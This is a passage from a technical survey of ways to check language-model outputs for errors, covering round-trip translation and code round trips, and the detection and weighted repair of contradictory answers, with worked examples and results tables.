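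Somers then used five online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and back again. He used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, to score the forward translations against human ones and the returned texts against the originals. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04. With another word-matching measure, the F-score, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered far too low to be useful.

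In a second experiment, he compared three easy texts, including a children's story and weather forecasts, with three hard ones. The forward scores separated the two groups, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six texts.

He attributes this to the systems falling back on word-for-word translation when they could not analyse a sentence. Such a translation is often poor but easy to reverse, so round trips through the worst translations recovered many of the original words. Those matching words raise the BLEU score even when the sentence is scrambled. One returned text that began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" scored 0.59 out of 1.

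Both experiments compared averages over whole texts, not single sentences. Somers also had no human ratings, and he acknowledged that people who judged meaning instead of shared words might reach a different result.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced the word count with measures of meaning. One of them, BERTScore, gives each piece of a sentence an embedding and matches pieces across the two sentences by how similar their embeddings are. Moon and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the outputs of systems from a 2019 competition back into the source language. They then compared the scores with human ratings, both for single sentences and for whole systems, averaged over many sentences.

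| Direction | Score | Correlation for whole systems | Rank agreement for single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English (7 languages) | Round trip, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| | Round trip, BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| | BLEU against a human translation | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Out of English (8 languages) | Round trip, BLEU | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | Round trip, BERTScore | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| | BLEU against a human translation | 0.91 | 0.37 |

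Comparing meanings clearly improved the round-trip check and made it useful for evaluating whole systems. For English to German, the correlation with human ratings was 0.95 across 22 systems, but the rank agreement for single sentences was 0.19.

Rank agreement is the share of pairs of translations that the score puts in the same order as the human raters, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A value of 0.19 means that the score ordered about 60% of pairs as the raters did, where guessing would give 50%. The averages in the table, 0.12 and 0.27, correspond to 56% and 63%. Judging single sentences is hard for any automatic score, and even BLEU, which uses a human translation for comparison, got only 61% and 68%.

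The results also varied by language, from slightly worse than chance for German into English to 79% of pairs for English into Kazakh. Moon and colleagues suggest that correlations were highest where the systems differed most in quality. When they kept only the top few systems, the correlations tended to fall towards zero or below. A tester using a strong current model is probably closer to the second case, with few errors and small differences to detect.

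Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, also compared meanings, but with less encouraging results. Their method did not match the best existing ones, although they thought it might still work for some language pairs.

### Copied text scores perfectly

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced much of the method's bad reputation to copying. Older statistical translators left words they did not recognise as they were. If an English–German system leaves "reclassified" in the German sentence, the backward step returns it unchanged. A better system that translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie" may get "Biotechnology" back and lose points because the word has changed.

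To test the explanation, Zhuo and colleagues built older-style statistical systems for six language directions and ran them twice, once copying unknown words and once dropping them. The correlation between round-trip and forward scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and 0.99 or 1.00 without it. Rank correlations also rose, but by less, from between −0.40 and 0.20 to between 0.20 and 1.00, so a few extreme scores may explain the near-perfect figures. The scores are again BLEU averages for each system.

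Their results for human ratings of single sentences are less encouraging. The table shows how those ratings correlate with round-trip scores, with COMET-QE (a program trained on human ratings to judge a translation alongside its source text), and with both together.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip scores | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET-QE | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.67 |

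A trained quality estimator is much better than a round trip at assessing a single translation, and combining the two adds only 0.01 to 0.02. Round trips therefore make more sense for languages and subjects that no trained estimator covers.

A tester can easily check for copying by counting the words in each output that are identical to the input, then reading the outputs where the count is unusually high. In English–German translation, Zhuo and colleagues found that a neural system left 9.5% of words unchanged, compared with 21.5% for a statistical system. Most of the words the neural system left unchanged were names that are the same in both languages.

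### Round trips with large language models

Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to rank current models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) first had three open models translate English passages into seven languages and back, running each model with and without long written reasoning. A language model compared the two English texts and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The share of passages that scored at least 80 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote on models' replies.

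That correlation is based on six model configurations, and it compares averages, not single passages. The threshold is also lenient, since a passage with four major errors passes if scores start from 100.

The main benchmark is harder because it sends each of 200 texts through four languages in a row, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, before returning to English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on routes through widely used languages and 59% on routes through rare ones, where the next best model passed 32% of the time. Long routes make failures common even for a good translator, because one bad step can spoil the result. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that such a route hides which language caused a failure, so a tester checking a single output should translate it into one language and straight back.

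They also tested sentences chosen to defeat round trips, such as idioms and ambiguous words, and the models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark. They conclude that the old objections mostly no longer hold. But two round-trip scores can agree because both miss the same errors. Their better argument comes from reading the translations: when an intermediate text was awkward or too literal, stronger models often kept the awkwardness when translating back, because their instructions told them to translate faithfully.

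Translating back faithfully helps catch clumsy phrasing but makes mistranslated idioms harder to catch. If a model translates "it's raining cats and dogs" into Spanish word by word, a faithful translation back produces the original English exactly, as with "tit for tat". A looser translation back might have produced "cats and dogs are falling from the sky" and revealed the error.

Round trips can also hide grammatical errors. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested over 50 models on round trips from English through 29 languages and, separately, on spotting grammatical errors in deliberately difficult sentences written by linguists. Models that translated competently were often close to guessing on the grammar test. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most mistakes were failures to reject a bad sentence. A model that doesn't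 notice a wrong ending in a Finnish sentence will probably translate it back into clean English, so the Finnish sentence will pass the check.

Burkert and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of the web text in a common training source. The backward step is therefore weakest in the languages where the forward step most needs checking, so false alarms will be most frequent there.

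### Programs: from code to description to code

Round trips suit programs better than sentences, because a computer can run the original and the new version and compare what they do. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, took a piece of working code, had a model describe it in at most 128 characters, and replaced the code with a comment containing the description. The same model then wrote new code from the comment. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed all the unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results.

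Their measure, round-trip correctness, is the average over several attempts:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f · N_b)) · Σ Σ sim(x̂, x)

Here *x* is the original code, x̂ a rebuilt version, N_f the number of descriptions and N_b the number of rebuilt versions for each description. The value of sim is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions with one rebuilt version each, so a piece of code scores 0.67 if two of its three rebuilt versions pass.

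A model can sometimes rebuild the code without the description because the surrounding program makes the missing code obvious. To measure this, the researchers repeated the backward step with only the comment "TODO: Implement" in place of the description. The results below are for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The last column is the round-trip score minus the published gain.

| Model | Solves the problem from a human description | Completes the round trip | Rebuilds the code without a description |
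|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Across all seven models tested, which are now several generations old, the first two columns had a correlation of 0.96, so the round trip ranked the models almost the same way as a benchmark with human descriptions did. A single pass can still be misleading, as the last column shows. With an empty comment in place of its own description, Gemini Nano 2 would have passed about four-fifths as often, and PaLM 2-S slightly more often. The tester should therefore also run the empty version, and ignore a pass if the empty version passes too.

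Every original program in this experiment was correct, so a failure could only mean that the model had described or rebuilt the code badly. To check a program that a model has just written, the loop has to begin with the user's request.

*InverseCoder* (2024), a method for training code models, measures consistency with a round trip. The model writes a program from a request, summarises that program, and writes a second program from the summary. The output is consistent if both programs do the same thing. IdentityChain, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, is similar. According to *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024), it compares the functional correctness of a program written from a human description with that of a program written from a summary of the first.

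When a test treats the first program as the standard, as *InverseCoder* does, a wrong program can pass easily. Suppose the request is for the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number, so for 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 instead of 3. The model then accurately summarises the program as "returns the second-to-last element of the sorted list" and writes a second program from that summary. The two programs agree on every input, although both are wrong. The mistake shows up only if the tester compares the summary with the request and sees that the summary omits "distinct", or runs the program on an example from the request.

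*Clover* (2023) closes this gap by checking three texts against one another: the code, a docstring (a plain-English comment saying what the code does), and formal annotations, which state in logic what must be true before and after the code runs. The programs are in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that can prove whether code satisfies its annotations.

GPT-4 rebuilds one text from another, and the system compares the results. For instance, GPT-4 writes annotations from the docstring alone, and writes code from the annotations alone to test whether they fully specify the program's behaviour. To compare two docstrings, it answers yes or no to whether they describe exactly the same behaviour. When GPT-4 writes code from annotations, the prompt hides the function's name, presumably because a name like "second_largest" would let it guess the program. GPT-4 also gets up to three rounds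 of error messages from the Dafny compiler, so that a missing bracket doesn't count as a contradiction.

In the example about the second-largest number, a program that omits the "distinct" requirement would conflict with a docstring that includes it. If the docstring is wrong as well, all three texts can consistently describe the wrong behaviour, so a person still has to compare the docstring with what they wanted. Adding comparisons also makes it more likely that a correct program will fail one of them.

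### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (2024) applies the same idea to ordinary questions. It first gives a model a few example questions with their answers, followed by the new question. Once the model has answered, the method reverses the prompt so that each example answer comes before its question, and puts the new answer at the end. A model then continues the pattern by writing a question that fits the new answer. This backward step can use the same model, a different one or several. The tester then compares the rebuilt questions with the original.

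Suppose the question is "Who starred in the 1975 film *Jaws*?" If the model answers "Roy Scheider, Robert Shaw and Richard Dreyfuss", the rebuilt question should be about *Jaws*. If it answers "Gene Hackman, Fernando Rey and Roy Scheider", the rebuilt question will probably be about *The French Connection*, so the answer fails the check.

The answer has to contain enough information to identify the question. Nobody can recover "Was 1900 a leap year?" from "no", and "1975" answers countless questions. The example questions help by fixing the form, so the backward step only has to recover the film's title. Asking for a fuller answer helps too, although extra detail can hide mistakes. A cast list with two right names and one wrong one may still lead back to *Jaws*, and an answer that repeats the film's title will lead back to it even if the names that follow are wrong. Repeating the title is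 another case of copying, so the tester should remove the question's words from the answer before reversing it.

Similarity scores can miss a conflict here too, since a rebuilt question about the 1978 film *Jaws 2* looks nearly the same as the original. It is safer to compare only the details the answer should determine, here the title and year.

### Setting up the backward step

Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both steps because they wanted to rank models, and a weak description from one model could have made another look bad at writing code. A tester checking an output has a different problem, since a model that made a mistake in the forward step is more likely than another model to reverse it in the backward step and so hide it. A different model is therefore usually the better choice for the backward step, though the two may still share some errors.

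Zhuo and colleagues tested something similar by adding a pair of translation systems that copy to a competition between three to five systems that did not copy. When each system translated its own output back, the check never picked out the pair. When all the systems translated one another's outputs back and the researchers averaged the scores, the check picked out both every time.

The backward system should be good but need not be the best. In Moon and colleagues' test on English–German systems, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was between 0.93 and 0.96 for six of eight backward systems and fell to 0.79 only for one that had barely begun training. A powerful backward system can also hide translation errors by correcting them. Moon and colleagues suspect that some of the systems did this, for example by turning "Kim" back into "Kim Jong Un" after the forward step had dropped part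 of the name.

Running the backward step several times reduces false alarms. The table assumes that 90% of outputs are right, that each backward attempt recovers the original from 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and that the attempts are independent.

| Rule for a pass | Outputs that fail, of 100 | Failing outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Passing outputs that are right |
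|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which must match | 16 | 44% | 70% | 96% |
| At least two of three match | 10 | 76% | 78% | 98% |
| At least one of three matches | 4 | 97% | 34% | 93% |

The majority rule does better than the single attempt on every measure. The third rule's flags are nearly always right, but it misses two-thirds of the errors. Attempts by one model are not really independent, so the true gain is smaller than the table shows. Three different models should come closer to the table's figures than three samples from one model.

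Running two programs is a better way to compare them than having a model read them, as long as the tests cover the cases that matter. Allamanis and colleagues use unit tests as a stand-in for proof that two programs always behave alike, because such proof is hard. Text can't be run, so the tester has to rely on a judgment of whether the meanings match.

A tester can measure how reliable the backward step is before trusting it. The tester can first run it on fifty human translations known to be good, to see how often a correct translation fails to match the original when converted back. The tester can then add an error to each translation, such as a changed number, a dropped "not" or two swapped names, and run the backward step again. The share of results that still match the original is the rate at which the backward step hides errors.

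## Finding the wrong answer among several that contradict each other

When a consistency check fails, the tester has two or more answers that can't all be true, and often can't tell which one is wrong. Suppose a model says in separate conversations that penguins are birds, that all birds lay eggs, and that penguins don't lay eggs. At least one of these answers is wrong, and changing any one of them would remove the conflict. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses 3,200 groups of questions to test whether models accept each premise but deny the conclusion that follows.

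To find the wrong answer, a system has to detect the conflict, narrow it to the answers that cause it, and choose which of those to change. Logic is enough for the first two steps, but the choice requires other information, such as how confident the model was in each answer.

### Detecting the conflict

The simplest way to detect a contradiction is to check the model's answers against written rules. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a dog, X is not a bird", taken largely from public databases of everyday facts. A program replaces X with "poodle" and looks for rules where the model answered yes to the condition and no to the conclusion. This takes little computation, but somebody has to write rules for every subject.

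An entailment model, a small model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, can do the same job without written rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called ConCoRD, which takes a language model's most likely answers to each question and turns each one into a sentence. The entailment model then compares the sentences two at a time, in both directions, and the system discards any result below a confidence threshold. In one example, the language model's top answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The entailment model classifies the two sentences as contradictory, and the system changes the answer about Afghanistan to the second most likely one, Kabul.

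Comparing two statements at a time can miss a conflict. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of three statements: a train arrives at 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two can be true together, but not all three. The penguin answers have the same structure. OpenAI's o3-mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it judged sets of this kind pair by pair, and 0.92 when it read each whole set at once.

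Song, Son and Lee also trained a small model to give a whole set one score, which is low when the statements fit together and high when they conflict. The model reached 0.98 on the kind of sets it was trained on. It fell to 0.43, roughly what guessing would give, when it was trained only on question-and-answer sets and tested on sets of logical sentences. A tester who uses a trained detector therefore needs examples from their own subject.

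The most rigorous option is to translate the answers into formal logic and pass them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true. The solver makes no logical mistakes, but a faulty translation can create a conflict or hide one. A language model is less reliable than a solver at this task. In *LogiConBench* (2026), 14 leading models were asked to list every consistent way to label a set of statements true or false, and the best one gave a fully correct list 34% of the time.

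### Narrowing the conflict

A solver may show that 30 answers can't all be true when the conflict involves only three of them. A minimal inconsistent set is more useful. It is a group of answers that conflict with each other but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. The three penguin answers are such a set. Adding "Do penguins live in the Arctic? No" would leave the group inconsistent but no longer minimal.

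The simplest way to find a minimal inconsistent set is deletion. The tester removes each answer in turn, checks whether the rest still conflict, and puts the answer back only if they don't. After one pass through the list, the remaining answers form such a set. With 30 answers, this takes 30 checks.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, use a faster method that splits the list in half. If one half contains a conflict by itself, the search ignores the other half. If neither does, the conflict spans both, so the search looks for the conflicting answers in each half while checking them together with answers from the other. The number of checks grows with k·log N, where N is the number of answers and k is the number in the conflict. Finding a conflicting pair among 30 answers takes on the order of ten checks, compared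 with 435 possible pairs and over a billion possible subsets.

A set of answers can contain several conflicts. If answers A, B and C can't all be true, and A, D and E can't all be true either, then dropping A alone resolves both conflicts. He et al. look for the smallest set of answers whose removal resolves every conflict found, remove those answers, and check the remaining ones again.

They tested this on groups of 30 factual statements to which they had added contradictions, and a language model judged whether statements were consistent with each other. On groups from the VitaminC dataset, five models that picked out a consistent subset directly, by reading all 30 statements at once, kept between 60% and 93% of the statements they should have kept. With the halving method, the same models kept at least 97%, though slightly more bad statements survived for four of the five. On a separate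 synthetic test, the halving method kept fewer good statements than the direct approach (88% against 99%), but also fewer bad ones.

However, counting removals is not enough to find the false statement. If two statements contradict each other and nothing else, removing either one resolves the contradiction, so the count is the same whether the method keeps the true statement or the false one.

### Flipping the cheapest answers

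The standard solution gives each answer a price. If the model's confidence in an answer is p, the price of changing that answer is

w = ln(p / (1−p))

The penalty for changing an answer is zero at a confidence of 0.5 and rises steeply as confidence approaches 1. The system then looks for the set of changes that removes every conflict with the lowest total penalty. Computer scientists call this problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT, and free solvers handle it well for hundreds of answers.

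| Question | Answer | Confidence *p* | Price of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a penguin a bird? | Yes | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Do all birds lay eggs? | Yes | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Do penguins lay eggs? | No | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The solver receives the three answers, a penalty for changing each one, and a rule it must satisfy: either a penguin isn't a bird, or not all birds lay eggs, or penguins lay eggs. Changing any one answer would satisfy the rule, and changing the last has the smallest penalty. The solver therefore changes "Penguins lay eggs" to yes, which is correct.

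The logarithm comes from probability theory. Suppose each confidence is accurate and the three answers are right or wrong independently. The chance that the first two are right and the third is wrong is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30, or about 0.26. The chance that only the second is wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.70, or about 0.07. Changing an answer replaces its factor p with 1−p, which divides the probability by p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the repair with the smallest total penalty is also the most probable one. ConCoRD multiplies the odds p/(1−p) directly, which is equivalent. BeliefBank instead used the model's confidence, multiplied by a constant, as the penalty.

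The tester divides the probability of each consistent combination by the total for all of them to get the chance of each repair given the conflict. The chance that penguins lay eggs rises from the model's original 30% to 75%.

### When a confident falsehood wins

If the questions are about flight instead of eggs, the model still answers that a penguin is a bird (0.95), but it also answers that all birds fly (0.90) and that penguins don't (0.85). Changing the last answer carries a penalty of 1.73, and changing "all birds fly" carries a penalty of 2.20, so the solver changes the true answer "penguins don't fly" to the false answer "penguins fly". The three answers are now consistent, but two of them are wrong instead of one.

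| What the repair changes | Price, eggs | Probability, eggs | Price, flight | Probability, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer about penguins | 0.85 | 64% | 1.73 | 47% |
| The answer about all birds | 2.20 | 17% | 2.20 | 30% |
| "A penguin is a bird" | 2.94 | 8% | 2.94 | 14% |
| Two or three answers | 3.04 or more | 12% | 3.93 or more | 10% |

The solver's output looks equally certain in both cases, but in the flight case the chosen repair has a probability of less than half. All the combinations in which penguins fly have a total probability of only 55%.

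Asking more related questions can fix this. Suppose the model also answers that an ostrich is a bird and that ostriches don't fly, both at 0.95. To keep "all birds fly", the solver now has to change one answer about penguins and another about ostriches, for a total penalty of about 4.7. The penalty for changing "all birds fly" is still 2.20, so the solver rejects that false generalisation. BeliefBank made a correction of this kind after its model called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate. The model had also called a pine a tree, so giving up "plant" would have broken several other rules, and the solver gave up "vertebrate" instead.

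Several weak answers can outweigh a strong, correct one. BeliefBank's model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. The solver reversed this because the model had also accepted that rats catch mice and have tails, among other things, and each of these statements slightly favoured "cat". The total penalty for changing four answers with a confidence of 0.65 is 2.48, more than the penalty for changing one answer with a confidence of 0.90. Adding the penalties assumes that the answers are independent evidence, although they may all reflect the same resemblance between rats and cats.

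*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case that closely matches the flight example. Asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model correctly rejected river deltas. But it was also highly confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. The solver kept these two false statements and reversed the correct answer.

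### What repair does to consistency and accuracy

Four systems from 2021 to 2023 established the method, using models that are now far out of date. They differ mainly in where their rules come from.

BeliefBank applied its hand-collected rules to 12,525 yes/no statements about 85 animals and plants. The test accounts for some of its large gain in accuracy. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, so there were many false yeses that rules such as "a dog is not a bird" could remove. The researchers also labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied and derived the rest of the labels from the rules, so the solver was enforcing the same rules that had produced much of the answer key.

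ConCoRD replaced those rules with an entailment model. On the same collection, with the smaller of two question-answering models, it reached an F1 of 0.914, compared with 0.862 when the solver used the hand-collected rules. The hand-collected rules were stricter and produced answers that were slightly more consistent (0.934 against 0.920) but less accurate. ConCoRD also raised the accuracy of two models that answer questions about images, from 65.6% to 70.6% and from 78.4% to 80.4%. It can only choose among the candidates it receives, here the model's top two answers. Always choosing the better of the two would have scored 82.4% and 88.2%.

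Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, had GPT-3 generate its own related statements. For each claim, the model wrote reasons why it might be true and reasons why it might be false, and then reasons for and against those reasons. The system kept only branches that ended in a statement that passed a negation check. Its weight for a statement E was

w = (P(true | E) − P(true | not E)) / (P(true | E) + P(true | not E))

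If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation, the weight is 0.5. If it gives both 0.9, the weight is zero, so a general tendency to answer "true" adds nothing. On three sets of everyday-knowledge claims, the method's accuracy was 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for majority voting over 20 sampled explanations. Not all of this gain comes from the solver, because the method also gathers more information. On the first set, the method's accuracy was 61.3% when it stopped at the first layer of reasons, about the same as majority voting.

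REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality*, took both the statements and the rules from a single model. For each multiple-choice question, it built a network of more than 350 statements on average. One question was whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model had answered yes for both, with more confidence for spiders, but the network contained the chain "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth", so the solver chose giraffes. Averaged over three whole datasets, however, such corrections barely improved accuracy.

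Recent work studies conflicts among answers to several questions about the same material. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) tested 18 models on 493 sets of linked questions, 1,904 questions in all. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. This gap is not very surprising, because one error is often enough to create a conflict. With about four questions per set and independent errors, a model that is right 83% of the time would get every answer right in about 49% of the sets. The paper's repair method uses an entailment model to find conflicts while the language model is answering.

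*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) presents 390 case files, each with a set of premises and five to eight linked questions. Its system translates each answer into logic and checks it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, a solver finds the answers responsible and the model gets up to about three attempts to revise. *LogicVault* works similarly and reduced contradictions by 78% across six models.

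| System | Test | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues, BeliefBank | 12,525 yes/no statements | 72.5% → 96.0% | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| Mitchell and colleagues, ConCoRD | Nearly the same statements | 83.5% → 92.0% | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
| Kassner and colleagues, REFLEX | EntailmentBank, 339 questions | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| | OBQA, 500 questions | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
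| | QuaRTz, 784 questions | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |
| Salla and colleagues | 390 case files | 56% → 94% | Little change |
| *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* | 493 sets, average of 17 models | +6.6 points | +2.8 points |

The consistency figures for the first three systems are not comparable with those for the last two. The first three figures are the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, and the last two are the share of whole sets that are consistent.

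Consistency improved everywhere, as expected when a program is designed to remove contradictions. Accuracy rose most where the rules added knowledge that the model lacked. BeliefBank's rules came from people and ConCoRD's from a separate model, while Salla and colleagues' solver supplied outside logic but no facts. But REFLEX drew its rules from the same model that had made the mistakes, and its accuracy hardly changed. Jung and colleagues' results fit this pattern too. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6% when they replaced a separate entailment model with GPT-3's own estimates of how statements were related.

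REFLEX raised accuracy by half a percentage point on 339 questions, a net gain of fewer than two correct answers. The repair therefore either changed few final answers or broke nearly as many as it fixed. The researchers examined 50 questions that the system got wrong. About 30% involved a missing rule, another 30% a false statement that the solver failed to correct, and about 10% a bad rule. One bad rule was that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal.

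A tester who wants to trust repaired answers should therefore use questions with known answers to count how many of the changed answers were wrong before the change and how many are right after it. A rise in consistency doesn't establish either number.

### Other ways to break the tie

**Majority among related answers.** If a model gives the same answer to five wordings out of six, the tester can discard the sixth. This is equivalent to weighted repair with equal weights. It doesn't settle the penguin case, where three different statements conflict and none has a majority, unless the tester adds more birds. A majority can also be wrong. Song, Son and Lee's trained model identified exactly which answers were the odd ones out in 92% of test cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. In one of their sets, a desk is brown according to two answers and pink according to a third. The third is wrong because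 the researchers built the set that way. If a model had mistaken a pink desk for a brown one, the same method would flag its only correct answer as the error. Taking the most common answer across rewordings left GPT-4.1's accuracy on short factual questions almost unchanged.

The tester can show the model its conflicting answers and ask again. Salla and colleagues do this whenever their solver finds a conflict. Kassner and colleagues tried a simpler version in BeliefBank, putting three earlier answers about the same animal or plant before each new question. The model stopped saying that swallows have gills when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Choosing the earlier answers at random raised F1 from 69.3 to 77.8 but left consistency at about 72%. Choosing the ones most likely to conflict with the new answer raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81%.

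Reminders can also spread errors. After the model had wrongly denied that a poodle is a mammal, a reminder of that answer led it to deny that a poodle is a dog. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025), in *From Self-Check to Consensus*, argue that having a model reflect on its answers, or several models debate them, often favours consistency over accuracy. The order of the questions also matters, because Salla and colleagues' system tends to revise the newest answer and keep the earlier ones. If the model had first said that all birds fly and later said, correctly, that penguins don't, the system would tend to revise the penguin answer.

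Looking up one answer in an outside source can settle the conflict, because a verified answer has a confidence of 1 and the solver never changes it. If the tester confirms that penguins don't fly, the remaining change with the lowest penalty is to "all birds fly". It makes sense to look up the answers on which the two repairs with the lowest penalties disagree.

Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD a sentence from a Wikipedia page that contained the answer and let it choose among the model's top four candidates. For "What was the first capital city of Australia?", the sentence changed its choice from Canberra to Melbourne. F1 rose by only 1.4 to 1.9 points, about a fifth of what a perfect choice among the four would have gained. In BeliefBank, a person corrected an average of six wrong answers after the first tenth of the questions. The final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points more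 than the corrections alone accounted for.

The safest response is to withhold the whole set, but this also discards the correct answers. Suppose a model gives 30 answers, 26 right and 4 wrong, and each wrong answer contradicts exactly one of the right ones. Withholding the set would discard 26 correct answers to avoid 4 wrong ones.

| What the tester does | Answers kept | Wrong answers among them |
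|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Drops one side of each conflict at random | 26 | 2 on average (8%) |
| Drops one side, the wrong one 80% of the time | 26 | 0.8 on average (3%) |
| Drops both sides of each conflict | 22 | 0 |
| Drops the whole set | 0 | 0 |

Withholding both sides of each conflict loses four correct answers, while withholding the whole set of answers loses 26. The tester only needs to find a minimal inconsistent set for each conflict, without deciding which answers are correct. Larger conflicts lose more correct answers, as withholding the three penguin answers loses two.

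A tester can also combine repair with abstention, for example by accepting the best repair only if it is more than 3 times as probable as the next one, and otherwise withholding the conflicting answers. The ratio is 3.9 in the egg example and 1.6 in the flight example, so this tester would correct the answer about eggs and withhold the conflicting answers about flight. The right threshold depends on how accurate the model's confidence is, so the tester has to set it using questions with known answers.

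## Whether consistency adds anything to the model's own confidence

Weighted repair uses the model's confidence to decide which of several conflicting answers to change. Confidence can also flag errors without any related questions, and measuring it takes one or two model calls, while a consistency check may take dozens. A consistency check is therefore worth running only if it catches errors that confidence misses.

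### Five ways to measure confidence

Suppose a tester asks "What was the capital of Brazil in 1950?" and the model replies "Rio de Janeiro". A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the three tokens of this reply had probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.99, the whole reply had a probability of 0.42, their product. Long replies have tiny products, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Converted back to a probability, that average is 0.75 per token here. Both scores reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact. For example, the 0.70 for "de" may only mean that the model could have stopped at "Rio".

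The tester can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the word "true". If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "true" and 0.08 to "false", the score is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Both scores require token probabilities, which aren't available for many closed models. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works with any model.

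The other two scores come from repeated samples. Suppose ten samples produce "Rio de Janeiro" four times, "Rio" twice, "Brasília" three times and "Salvador" once. The first two replies mean the same thing, so the resampling agreement is 0.6. Entropy measures how widely the replies spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies in group k. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Treating "Rio" as a separate answer would raise it to 1.28, so the replies have to be grouped by meaning first. Entropy is the same for every reply to a question, so it can show that a question is risky but not whether "Rio" is a better answer than "Salvador".

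### Testing for added value

Higher accuracy among the answers that pass a check doesn't prove that the check adds anything to the model's own confidence, because confident answers may pass more often. The table shows two hypothetical checks on the same 1,000 answers, where 90% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones are correct.

| Group | Answers | Right, first check | Right, second check |
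|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, passes | 540 | 486 (90%) | 500 (93%) |
| High confidence, fails | 60 | 54 (90%) | 40 (67%) |
| Low confidence, passes | 160 | 80 (50%) | 104 (65%) |
| Low confidence, fails | 240 | 120 (50%) | 96 (40%) |
| All that pass | 700 | 566 (81%) | 604 (86%) |
| All that fail | 300 | 174 (58%) | 136 (45%) |

A tester who already knows the model's confidence learns nothing from the first check, even though answers that pass it are right 81% of the time and answers that fail it 58%. The second check does add information, because a high-confidence answer that fails it is right 67% of the time instead of 93%.

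Real scores are seldom just high or low, so the general test uses two regressions on questions with known answers:

log(p / (1−p)) = b₀ + b₁ · confidence

log(p / (1−p)) = b₀ + b₁ · confidence + b₂ · consistency

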